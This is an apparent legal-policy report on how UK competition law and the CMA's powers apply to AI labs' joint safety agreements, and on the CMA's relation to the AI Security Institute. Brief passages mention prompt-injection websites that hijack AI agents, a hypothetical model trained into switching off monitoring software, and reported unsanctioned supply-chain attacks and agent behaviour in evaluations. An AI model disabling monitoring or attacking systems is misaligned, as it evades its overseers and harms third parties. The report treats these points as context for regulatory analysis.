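### Stronger investigation powers

The DMCC Act makes it riskier to delete evidence. Under section 121, anyone who knows or suspects that the CMA is investigating a breach, or is likely to, must not falsify, hide or destroy documents that they know or suspect are relevant. This duty can begin before the CMA has contacted anyone. A lab that hears that a customer has complained to the CMA about a joint delay should turn off automatic deletion of staff messages. It should probably also keep the logs of any AI agents that worked on the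 agreement, because the Competition Act treats information recorded in any form as a document.

The CMA can now require anyone with relevant information to give an interview. Previously it could compel only people connected with a business under investigation. The new power would let it question, for example, a former employee of an outside evaluator about what the labs had told each other. In a trial for the cartel offence, prosecutors generally can't use a compelled answer against the person who gave it, unless that person later gives evidence that contradicts it.

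Keeping documents in California gives an AI lab little protection from the CMA's demands for them. During the vehicle recycling investigation, BMW and Volkswagen disputed the CMA's power to demand documents from their German parent companies, and the Court of Appeal ruled for the CMA. Macfarlanes' *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill*, written before the Act passed, explains that the new wording removes any remaining doubt about this power. The CMA can demand material held abroad from a company that has a UK connection or is under investigation. An American evaluator with no British business might be able to refuse, at least until the CMA suspected it of taking part in the breach.

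The Act raises the maximum penalties for businesses for obstruction, which were £30,000, plus £15,000 a day if the obstruction continued. A business can now face a fixed penalty of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover and a daily penalty of up to 5% of its daily turnover. For Alphabet, with annual revenue of $350 billion, those limits would be $3.5 billion and about $48 million a day. The old limits still apply to individuals.

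### How strategic market status works

The separate regime for powerful digital firms, in Part 1 of the Act, does not depend on an agreement or a breach of competition law. It works in these steps:

1. **Investigation.** The CMA normally has nine months to decide whether a firm has strategic market status in a particular digital activity. The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, for example because many other businesses depend on it. The CMA has to look at least five years ahead. The firm's group must also have turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.
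2. **Designation.** This lasts for five years and covers only the activity the CMA has named. It does not by itself restrict what the firm may do.
3. **Conduct requirements.** The CMA can then impose rules on how the firm carries on that activity. According to the law firm Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action*, each rule must be proportionate and serve "fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency".
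4. **Enforcement.** If the CMA suspects a breach, it has six months to investigate. It can order the firm to comply and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. People harmed by a breach can also sue.

The activity must be linked to the UK, but under section 4 of the DMCC Act a significant number of UK users is enough. An American company with no British office could therefore qualify.

A designated firm must also report certain acquisitions to the CMA before completing them. The duty applies when the firm's stake in a business with UK links reaches 15%, or passes 25% or 50%, and the deal is worth at least £25 million. The firm must wait five working days after the CMA accepts the report, so that the CMA can decide whether to investigate. Most other companies can choose whether to notify the CMA of a merger.

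If Google and two rivals set up a jointly owned company to test models for safety, Google might have to report its stake. The other two would not have to unless the CMA had designated them as well.

### Google, Apple and the treatment of AI

The CMA designated Google in general search and search advertising on 10 October 2025, after an investigation that began in January. Google handles about 90% of general search queries in the UK, according to Kennedys. The CMA included AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's AI-written answers to searches, but left out the Gemini assistant. It promised to keep Gemini under review because it was uncertain how the market would develop. According to Macfarlanes' *Key takeaways from the CMA's first round of SMS designations*, the CMA could investigate again at any time during the designation and add an activity that it considers similar or connected to search.

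The boundary therefore depends on the product, not the underlying technology. The CMA can make rules for AI Overviews but not yet for the Gemini assistant, even if Google uses the same model for both.

Later that month the CMA designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Designates Google's Mobile Platform for Five Years* (2026), Google's designation covers Android, app distribution, the Chrome browser and Blink, the software that displays web pages in Chrome. The CMA has so far relied partly on commitments from Apple instead of formal requirements. AiSeek's *UK Competition Regulator Designates Apple With Strategic Market Status* (2026) reports that Apple's commitments cover app review, data use and interoperability.

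The CMA imposed the new regime's first formal requirement on Google on 3 June 2026, after publishers complained that they had too little choice over how Google used their work. The *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content. Two more requirements followed on 17 June. One lets users transfer their search data to other companies. The other, set out in the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), makes Google rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI search features.

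The CMA has not yet decided on the proposal that matters most to rival labs. On 23 September the CMA (2026) proposed that Google should let people choose a search service when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and prompt them again every year. AI assistants could appear among the choices if they met certain criteria, including technical and security requirements. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans* that the CMA was still working out those criteria.

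*Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google opposes including AI assistants and OpenAI wants wider eligibility. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search company, fears that the method of allocating places could favour large AI apps. *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the CMA was still studying the responses in early November and expected to decide by the end of 2026.

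### A different test from section 9

Designating a company under the Act does not exempt its agreements from the Chapter I prohibition. If Google joins an agreement to limit the pace of AI development, the agreement needs the section 9 exemption, as it would if only undesignated labs had signed.

The DMCC Act has its own exemption, for countervailing benefits, but it excuses only a breach of a conduct requirement. If the firm shows that its conduct meets the conditions, the CMA must close the investigation. These conditions resemble those in section 9, but meeting one set does not necessarily satisfy the other.

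| Question | Section 9 | Countervailing benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What does it excuse? | An agreement that restricts competition | A designated firm's breach of a conduct requirement |
| Whose benefits count? | Consumers of the restricted product | Users and potential users of the designated activity |
| How large must the benefits be? | Enough to compensate those consumers | Enough to outweigh the harm to competition |
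| Was the conduct necessary? | Each restriction must be indispensable | The benefits must be impossible without the conduct, which must also be proportionate |
| How much competition must remain? | The parties must not be able to eliminate it for a substantial part of the products | The conduct must not eliminate or prevent effective competition |
| When does it apply? | Whenever someone challenges the agreement | When the CMA investigates the breach |

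Google would find it easier to count the benefits of a safety measure under the DMCC Act. Section 9 largely ignores benefits to people who don't use the restricted product, which is a serious problem when the product is a chatbot with few subscribers. But nearly everyone in the UK uses Google search or might, so if Google blocked something that endangered the public, most of the people it protected would count as users or potential users. Google would still need evidence that the danger was real and that a milder measure would not have worked.

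### When a duty to give access conflicts with safety

Many conduct requirements make a powerful firm more open to others, whereas safety measures often keep somebody out. The two could therefore conflict.

The fair ranking requirement could create a mild conflict with safety cooperation. Suppose several labs warn each other about websites containing hidden instructions that hijack AI agents, and Google removes those sites from AI Mode. Under the requirement, Google must give publishers enough notice of important changes to its ranking and let them raise concerns, but detailed notice might show attackers how to avoid detection. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* allows Google to depart from the CMA's interpretation of the requirement if it can demonstrate that it still complies. Google would be safest if it checked each site itself and gave the owner a way to challenge the removal. Relying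 on a rival's list alone would make it harder to show that its criteria were objective.

Choice screens could produce a sharper conflict. Suppose the final rule requires Google to include any popular assistant that meets the CMA's criteria. A small developer's assistant meets them but fails a stricter test that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted as a common standard. The three labs have agreed not to help distribute any assistant that fails, so Google leaves this one off the screen.

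Google's agreement with the other labs would not excuse the breach, but Google could claim countervailing benefits if, for example, the test had shown that strangers could make the assistant empty a user's bank account. Even if the CMA accepted that claim and closed its investigation, the developer could still sue all three labs under Chapter I for agreeing to shut it out. OpenAI would look especially bad because its own assistant might have been competing for the same place on the screen.

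The labs could avoid this by taking their evidence to the CMA, which could add the danger to its security criteria or change the requirement later. If the requirement itself obliged Google to exclude assistants with that flaw, agreements that Google made to comply would probably fall outside Chapter I, because a conduct requirement is a legal requirement made under an Act. This is a reason for the CMA to settle the security criteria carefully now, before any company has a product to defend.

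### Google and the undesignated labs

The CMA cannot impose conduct requirements on OpenAI or Anthropic because it has not designated either as having strategic market status. It could in principle investigate the supply of AI assistants as a digital activity. But to designate a lab, it would have to find that the lab's market power was entrenched, which is difficult when rivals keep overtaking each other. A long-term agreement to limit the pace of AI development might strengthen the case for designating the leading lab, because its position would look more secure if the labs stayed roughly where they were.

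Microsoft may be the next company designated, though for its business software. The CMA proposed this in October 2026, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. The proposal covers five activities, including Microsoft's desktop operating system and its productivity software. Later work may cover AI features in productivity tools, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Microsoft argues that the scope is too broad and that commercial success doesn't prove entrenched power.

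Undesignated labs still have to follow consumer law, which the DMCC Act lets the CMA enforce by imposing fines itself. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that the usual rules applied, including the duty not to mislead customers or leave out key information. A lab could break those rules, as well as Chapter I, if it sold annual subscriptions by promising frequent new models while secretly bound by an agreement to pause.

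A safety agreement could conflict with duties that Google has under the Act and its partners don't. Google should therefore keep the right to leave a joint standard, or to depart from it, whenever a conduct requirement makes this necessary. This exception would weaken the standard in search and on Android phones, where Google reaches the most people. The CMA could not compensate by using conduct requirements to slow the whole industry, because each requirement binds only one firm in one activity, and the Act does not allow them to be imposed for the purpose of preventing accidents.

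## What has the CMA said about AI models, and how does its role fit with the AI Security Institute's?

No UK body is responsible for both competition between AI labs and the safety of their models. The CMA enforces competition and consumer law, and most of what it has published about AI models is about keeping the market open. The AI Security Institute tests models for dangers, but only when the developer agrees. A safety agreement between labs would matter to both bodies, but neither could make it lawful.

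### The foundation models review

The CMA began reviewing foundation models in May 2023, after the government asked regulators to consider how they could support AI. A foundation model is a large model, trained on vast amounts of data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The CMA published its first report on 18 September 2023, according to its review page, *AI Foundation Models* (2023).

In that report the CMA proposed seven principles for the industry, which Linklaters' *Carrot beats stick?* lists as accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. In April 2024 it confirmed six. Flexibility was no longer a separate principle, and the freedom to switch between providers now came under choice. In its strategic update that month, the CMA (2024) described the six in these terms:

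- **Access:** developers can get data, computing power, expertise and funding without undue restrictions, and new entrants can challenge early leaders.
- **Diversity:** customers have a variety of models to choose from, both open-source and closed.
- **Choice:** customers can use several services, switch between them and take their data with them.
- **Fair dealing:** firms do not engage in anti-competitive conduct, such as unfairly favouring their own products.
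- **Transparency:** customers know the risks and limitations of the models they use.
- **Accountability:** developers, and the firms that build on their models, take responsibility for what they control.

The principles are not law, so the CMA could not fine a lab merely for ignoring one.

The CMA became more worried between the two versions. "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns," its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in a CMA press release. The CMA's update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), sets out three concerns. Firms that control computing power, data or expertise might keep them from rivals. Powerful firms might use their existing products, such as phones and office software, to steer customers towards their own AI services. Partnerships between large technology firms and AI developers might extend the large firms' market power.

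The CMA promised another update for autumn 2024, but the review's timetable ends in April 2024. Its fullest statement on these markets therefore dates from when many people still regarded GPT-4 as a leading model, long before the labs proposed to slow down together.

### How the review treated safety

The CMA left online safety and security out of the 2023 review, according to a CMA press release. In 2024 it described safety as "not directly within" its remit, but said it should make sure policymakers understood how their decisions would affect competition.

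The CMA thought that rules so burdensome that only large firms could comply might keep smaller ones out of the market. It also thought that targeted and proportionate rules could help competition by making models safer and so giving customers more confidence in them.

The CMA also thinks competition can make models safer. Its *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) argues that developers have to improve accuracy, reliability and safety if their customers can go elsewhere. Labs that want to pace AI development together argue that competition pushes them to move too fast. Both could be right about different dangers. A bank will notice if a chatbot gives its customers wrong answers, and can switch to another. It is much less likely to notice a small chance that the model will help somebody attack a power station, and it would suffer little of the harm.

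During the review, developers told the CMA they were contributing to industry safety standards, and pointed to bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. The CMA reported this without objecting. It urged firms to look for weaknesses in their models, for example through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But its discussion of accountability does not cover whether joint work on safety would comply with the Chapter I prohibition.

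Another participant in the review said that standardised benchmarks are necessary for effective competition but hard and expensive to build, and that firms may have little incentive to build and share them. This strengthens the case for joint testing. The participant suggested that government and independent third parties could help. If the Institute published a good test for dangerous capabilities, small labs would not have to pay for one designed by their largest rivals.

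### Do the principles favour joint restraint?

The CMA's principles mostly count against agreements to limit the pace of AI development. The CMA considers it "essential to preserve fully independent, competing offerings between different model developers", and wants "sharp-edged competition" between the largest firms as well as from newcomers. If four leading labs agreed to hold back their next models, they would reduce this competition.

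Diversity is the hardest principle to reconcile with a capability cap. In 2023 it meant a sustained diversity of business models, including open and closed, according to Burness Paull's *CMA proposes new competition and consumer principles for AI foundation models*. In the 2024 wording, both open and closed models "push the frontier of new capabilities", which a cap would prevent.

Labs could make a better argument for a pause based on access. The CMA does not want successful developers to gain an entrenched advantage by being first, and smaller labs could catch up if the leaders alone paused. But the CMA wants newcomers to catch up by competing. An agreement among the leaders might also fix their positions relative to each other, and any small lab that had to join would gain nothing from it.

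Sharing safety information fits the CMA's principles much better. A lab that explains a model's weaknesses to the businesses using it follows the principles of transparency and accountability. Warning rivals about a shared flaw helps them meet the same principles, provided the warning leaves out commercial plans.

Common safety standards could be justified, but they could also restrict competition more than necessary. Suppose labs agree that every developer must be able to monitor how customers use its model and cut off dangerous users. Closed models can meet that standard because customers reach them through the developer's servers, but open-source models usually can't because users can run them on their own computers. There might be a sound reason for the standard, since one developer told the CMA that bad actors can remove an open model's safeguards more easily. But the CMA said it would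 be concerned if the market did not sustain a range of models, including open-source ones, and this reduced choice. The labs would need to show why a milder rule, perhaps limited to the most dangerous capabilities, would not be enough.

These principles suggest what the CMA would look for first, though a court would not decide a case on them. A lab asking the CMA for guidance on a safety agreement should explain what development the labs will still do independently.

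### The partnership inquiries

In 2024 the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. It accepted that such deals can help independent developers, which often need a cloud company's computing power. It was more concerned about deals that gave one partner influence over how the other developed its models, particularly where the two exchanged information and their incentives might align.

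The CMA looked at five partnerships under its merger rules, and did not block or impose conditions on any of them.

| Partnership | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Not a merger the CMA could investigate |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but unlikely to harm competition substantially |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Below the size thresholds for UK merger control |
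| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but had not gained control |

Malloch, Green and Rudra, lawyers at Linklaters, write that the British and EU reviews of AI partnerships all ended in "unconditional clearance". That is slightly imprecise for the UK, since in four of the five cases the CMA found no merger that it could clear or block. The CMA considered harm to competition only in the case of Inflection, whose chief executive and other staff Microsoft had hired.

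None of these decisions approves a safety agreement, because merger control and Chapter I involve different legal tests. If anything, the findings make Chapter I harder to avoid. Google could hardly claim to form one undertaking with Anthropic after the CMA found that it lacked even material influence over the company. Microsoft and OpenAI would have trouble too, since influence short of control does not normally make two companies one undertaking. An agreement between either pair to delay competing models would therefore need the same justification as one between companies with no ties.

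A safety exchange can also be riskier when one company has invested in the other. Google competes with Anthropic and has money invested in it, so it would lose less than an ordinary rival if customers moved to Anthropic's models. If the two also exchanged results for unreleased models, their relationship would have both of the features that worried the CMA in 2024.

### The joint statement of July 2024

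The CMA repeated most of these concerns in the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024), which it issued with the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the FTC. The four authorities identified three risks: concentrated control of key inputs, the extension of existing market power into AI, and partnerships that let major firms co-opt their challengers. They proposed the principles of fair dealing, interoperability and choice.

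They did not discuss cooperation on safety. But they promised to examine closely any claim that making products work together requires weaker privacy or security, so labs should expect scepticism if they jointly refuse to connect with a rival's AI agent on security grounds. They also noted that competitors could use algorithms to share competitively sensitive information, a risk that could arise if labs let their agents exchange incident reports automatically.

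Each authority remained free to decide cases independently, and at least three of the four officials who signed the statement have since left their posts. The statement is therefore weak evidence of how US or EU authorities would treat a safety agreement now.

### AI agents and consumer law

The CMA's work on AI in 2026 has been more practical. In March it published research and guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with limited supervision. According to Malloch and colleagues, the CMA uses the guidance to explain how consumer law applies to agents and to warn about unreliable results, biased algorithms and designs that manipulate users.

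The CMA applied this approach before Meta launched its agent, Muse, in November. It discussed the launch with Meta for several weeks, and Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. The CMA says suppliers must design agents around customers' "safety, security and interests". It also says users should know what access they are giving an agent and be able to control how much it does without asking them.

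This is the closest the CMA comes to regulating the safety of AI products, and it needs no agreement between labs, because each supplier has to comply on its own. Suppose several suppliers agreed that no agent could spend more than £100 without the user's approval. Consumer law doesn't set that limit, so they could not claim that it required their agreement. Without this common standard, a supplier with better fraud controls might have offered customers a higher limit.

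### What the AI Security Institute can do

The government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023. The Institute's website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government has reportedly since abolished. The Institute's tests cover cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

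The AI Security Institute has achieved a good deal through voluntary cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and notes that AI safety charities around the world use its testing tools. But the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model, so it relies on the labs' goodwill.

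The CMA has stronger powers than the Institute, but over a narrower set of questions. It can demand documents and impose fines, and under the DMCC Act it can also examine a designated firm's systems and, where appropriate, test them. For example, it could insist on testing the AI in Google's search engine to see whether it treated publishers fairly. It could not use that power simply to find out whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. The Institute could test for that, but would need Google's permission.

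### Passing safety information through the Institute

The Institute could still be useful to labs that want to warn each other. It sells nothing when it tests models for the government, so it is probably not an undertaking in that role. A testing agreement between it and one lab would therefore normally fall outside Chapter I. The usual rules on intermediaries would still apply to information that labs share with each other through the Institute.

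Suppose Lab A gives the Institute an unreleased model, and the testers find that a certain training method has taught it to switch off monitoring software. The Institute could handle the discovery in this way:

1. It tells Lab A everything, so that Lab A can repair the model.
2. It removes the model's name, scores and expected release date from its findings.
3. It describes the method and the fault to every developer that might be affected, including small ones.
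4. Each developer decides for itself what to do.

No lab learns a rival's plans, and nobody has agreed to hold anything back. The Institute would need to be careful about timing as well as content, because if it told Lab B it was too busy to test anything in February, Lab B might guess a rival was about to launch.

Publishing the findings would be safer still under competition law, because customers would learn of them at the same time as rivals. The AI Security Institute did this on 28 September 2026, reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But some findings are too dangerous to publish, and others reveal commercial secrets. In January the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to say which labs had given the Institute early access to their models, citing "commercial and security sensitivities",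 according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Labs would also want to know that their information was secure. The Institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during one of its cyber tests. It said on 1 October that it had improved the security of its evaluations but had more work to do. Until that work is finished, a lab might reasonably prefer to let the Institute test a model without giving it a launch plan.

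If, however, the Institute brings four labs together and suggests that they all wait a month, any agreement between them to do so is a pace limit. Official encouragement does not excuse it, though the Institute's presence might help show that the labs were worried about a real danger. The Institute would do better to publish its concern and let each lab respond on its own, or to ask ministers for an exclusion order before calling the meeting.

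### Are there formal links between the two?

The CMA and the Institute do not appear to have a published agreement. In its 2024 strategic update, the CMA named many of the bodies it worked with on AI, but not the Institute. The CMA's main partners are the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the Information Commission, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. The forum wrote to ministers about personal AI agents on 16 November 2026.

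The CMA and the Cabinet Office have a formal arrangement for sharing information about deals that might threaten national security, set out in their *Operation of the National Security and Investment Act 2021*. The Institute agreed in May 2026 to exchange information on advanced AI capabilities with its Australian counterpart, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*.

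The Enterprise Act restricts what the CMA may do with information from its investigations, so the CMA could not freely pass the Institute evidence of a dangerous model. But the CMA can demand relevant documents from third parties, probably including the Institute, since the Competition Act binds the Crown. What a lab tells the Institute about a rival could therefore be used in a competition case.

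The CMA and the Institute could settle much of this in a short memorandum. The CMA could approve a standard form for hazard warnings, and the Institute could advise the CMA on whether a danger was real. That advice would be valuable in a section 9 case, where the CMA would otherwise depend heavily on the labs' own experts.

### Uneven access to models in 2026

A scheme that runs through the Institute works only if labs give it their models. Anthropic gave it an early version of Mythos in April 2026, but not Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, this was the first Anthropic model to miss the Institute's pre-release tests, although similar American organisations received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT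 reports* notes that the Institute still tested GPT-6 Astra in September, so the omission might have been a one-off decision.

It soon looked more like American policy. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June executive order had already envisaged that the US government would see certain models before any other trusted partner. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before the British testers did. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

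The dispute was short. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The episode also raises the competition question of whether two labs agreed with each other to keep their models from the Institute. If they had, they would have stopped competing on independent testing. Nothing in the reports suggests that they did, and if each lab only followed the White House's request, they made no agreement with each other.

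### The retreat from compulsory testing

If testing were compulsory, the Institute would no longer depend on goodwill. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In August 2026 Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that by October the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

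On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed a law requiring independent tests. He told the BBC that Britain could do little alone because the US and China dominate advanced AI (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He also warned that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

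The September dispute makes that warning plausible. If a lab had been required to give its model to British testers before release while the White House was asking it not to, it might have launched later in the UK. But the dispute also shows that the voluntary system is weak, because one request from Washington was enough to put the Institute's access in doubt. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, says that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth".

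The government's choice also matters under Chapter I because, without a law that makes labs wait for test results, labs that want to wait for each other's tests must justify the delay themselves.

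## How has the government's growth policy changed CMA enforcement?

The CMA's priorities will partly determine whether it investigates a safety agreement, and since early 2025 the government has pressed it to put economic growth first. The CMA has clearly become more lenient towards mergers, but it is harder to tell whether it has become more lenient towards cartels. The Chapter I prohibition has not changed.

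### A new chair and a new steer

In January 2025 Marcus Bokkerink left as the CMA's chair, two years into a five-year term. The government said it had accepted his resignation, but A&O Shearman's *Strategic steer and CMA policy proposals* calls the resignation forced. The web developer Lawson (2026) recounts in the blog post *CMA* that Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, replaced Bokkerink. Gurr has since become permanent chair.

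Three weeks after Bokkerink left, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, published a draft strategic steer, a statement of what the government wants the CMA to prioritise. The government published the final version, *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), on 15 May. In it, the government describes growth as its overriding priority and asks the CMA to favour action that supports growth and investment. It also wants the CMA to avoid duplicating foreign authorities' work where that work has already dealt with a problem in the UK, and to help deliver the government's AI opportunities action plan. The steer mentions net zero but not AI safety.

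The CMA had started to change before the government's steer. In the CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), Gurr dates the process to late 2024. The CMA's "4Ps" programme promises faster decisions (pace), clearer expectations (predictability), more targeted action (proportionality) and better contact with businesses (process). In competition cases, proportionality can mean sending a warning letter or accepting a company's promises instead of pursuing a fine, as long as this doesn't weaken deterrence. An AI lab that accidentally revealed a launch date during a joint test might therefore get a warning letter instead of a fine.

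### What ministers cannot direct

A government steer to the CMA is not legally binding. The CMA has regard to it but keeps full independence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government’s 2025 Strategic Priorities for the CMA*. Freshfields' *The UK Government’s Strategic Steer to the CMA* adds that ministers' settled practice is to stay out of specific cases. The 2025 steer applies only where the CMA has discretion, and the CMA must interpret it in line with the competition statutes.

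Ministers can therefore use a strategic steer to influence which cases the CMA opens, but not to decide what breaks the law. They could not use one to order the CMA to drop a case against four labs or to count benefits that section 9 excludes. They would need an exclusion order or a new Act to make a joint pause lawful.

Ministers do have informal influence. The CMA must report each year on how it has applied the steer, and its leaders almost certainly understood the significance of Bokkerink's departure.

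When the CMA has a choice, it applies five published principles, which the CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) sets out. The earlier example of a four-week delay, which costs subscribers £30 million, shows how they might work for a safety agreement:

- **Strategic significance:** the case would fit the CMA's aims well, because it concerns innovation in a sector the government wants to grow.
- **Impact:** £30 million is small next to the £3.3 billion a year that the CMA says it saves consumers, but a decision would also influence later agreements.
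- **Whether the CMA is best placed to act:** an American court or the European Commission might already be considering the same agreement.
- **Resources:** the CMA would need experts who could judge whether the tests made the models safer.
- **Risk:** the CMA could lose on appeal, or break up an agreement that would have prevented an accident.

The CMA could reasonably take a case or turn it down. It would find a case harder to turn down if the delay lasted a year or the labs had kept the delay secret.

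### Mergers and market investigations

The growth policy has had its clearest effect on mergers. Cleary Gottlieb explains that the CMA is now more willing to wait and see whether foreign authorities resolve its concerns about global deals. The CMA has also dropped its long-standing preference for structural remedies, such as selling part of a business, over promises about future behaviour.

The government wants to go further by changing how the CMA makes decisions. The Department for Business and Trade published a consultation on this, *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026), on 20 January 2026. At present, independent panel members decide in-depth merger cases and market investigations, in which the CMA examines a whole market even if nobody has broken the law. The government would replace the panel members with committees of the CMA's board. According to Linklaters' *Government proposes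 amends to UK competition regime*, the government wants this change because the CMA's senior leaders answer to Parliament for its performance, but the law keeps them out of its most important decisions. The government would also combine market studies and market investigations into a single, faster review.

The CMA supported "the vast majority" of the package in its response, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, but the law firm Osborne Clarke reports that several proposals received highly critical feedback. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* reports that the government still included a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech in May, before it had formally responded to the consultation. A speaker in the debate on the speech warned that removing the panel could make decisions less independent (Parallel Parliament, *King’s Speech Debate*, 2026). The government says it will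 protect the CMA's independence from ministers, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Antitrust Regime Set For Further Reform As Government Pushes Growth Agenda*.

In *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*, Paul Weiss did not expect most of the major changes to take effect before the end of 2026. The reforms would not alter Chapter I, but a quicker market review would give the CMA another way to intervene in AI without proving that labs had made an unlawful agreement.

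The July 2026 consultation on collective claims also covers Chapter I investigations. Clifford Chance describe a proposal to let the officials who open a case also help decide it, which would speed up investigations but remove a safeguard against bias. Courts could also consider a director's conduct at overseas companies when deciding whether to disqualify them, which would matter to executives of American labs.

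The government also proposes fines of up to £300,000 for businesses with no turnover, or with turnover that doesn't reflect their size. Under the present limit of 10% of turnover, a lab with billions of pounds of investment and no sales could pay nothing, though a £300,000 fine would still do little to deter it.

### What changed under Andy Burnham

Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, while science and innovation went to the Department for Business and Trade, which sponsored the CMA. That department became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science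 and Trade. It presumably still sponsors the CMA, but that role does not include deciding the CMA's cases.

Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the break-up as short-termism. It changes less for AI labs than it might seem to, because competition policy and the AI Security Institute were already in different departments and still are. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works in both departments, which might help if ministers ever had to prepare an exclusion order quickly.

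Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reports that Reynolds, who issued the 2025 steer, left the business department in September 2025 and returned under Burnham to run the enlarged department. In September 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, another think tank, called for a new steer stating that bold enforcement is good for growth. According to Lawson, a CMA director replied that this was "a question for the government". The government said it backed the CMA to use its tools "as robustly as it considers necessary" but did not promise a new steer, so the 2025 one appears to remain in force.

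### American trade pressure

The UK has also faced American pressure over its digital rules. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that burden American technology companies. That August he extended the threat to countries with digital markets regulations.

The CMA still designated Google and Apple two months later, and in October 2026 it proposed to designate Microsoft. But it has accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google on some issues where it could have sought binding rules. Lawson suspects that Gurr's background at Amazon may have made the CMA timid. American pressure or the CMA's own preference for quick, negotiated results might also explain its choice. The public evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

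If the CMA fined four American labs over a safety agreement, the US government might well object. Objecting would be awkward if the labs had agreed to slow down, though, because the Trump administration has criticised their request for an exemption.

### Has cartel enforcement softened?

The CMA opened one new Competition Act case in 2025, compared with five in 2024, according to Cleary Gottlieb. The 2025 case concerned companies that provide waste services to local authorities. These numbers are too small to prove a change of policy, and they include abuse of dominance cases as well as Chapter I cases. In February 2026 the CMA opened its investigation into hotel data sharing, which is closer to what labs might do.

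The CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) covers cases in regulated sectors, such as finance and energy, where other regulators share the CMA's powers. The number of new cases in these sectors rose from one to four, including the Financial Conduct Authority's investigations involving Mastercard, Visa and PayPal.

| Measure | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines in the CMA's annual chart | £108.7m | £77.7m |
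| Voluntary payments by companies | None | £130m |
| New competition cases in regulated sectors | 1 | 4 |
| Infringement decisions in regulated sectors | 2 | 0 |

The total fines for 2025/26 are poor evidence of how tough the CMA has been since the steer. They match the fines in the vehicle recycling case, which the CMA announced on the first day of that financial year after an investigation that began well before the steer. The total also varies widely without a change of policy, from £132 million in 2022/23 to £89 million in 2023/24.

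In its annual plan, the CMA claims about £200 million in penalties from competition enforcement. It probably reached that figure by adding voluntary payments to fines. The payments include £100 million for affordable housing from housebuilders that the CMA had investigated over a suspected anti-competitive agreement. The CMA accepted that money as part of a set of commitments, which normally end a case without a ruling on whether anyone broke the law. AI labs might welcome such a deal, but it would not clarify for others which exchanges between competitors are lawful.

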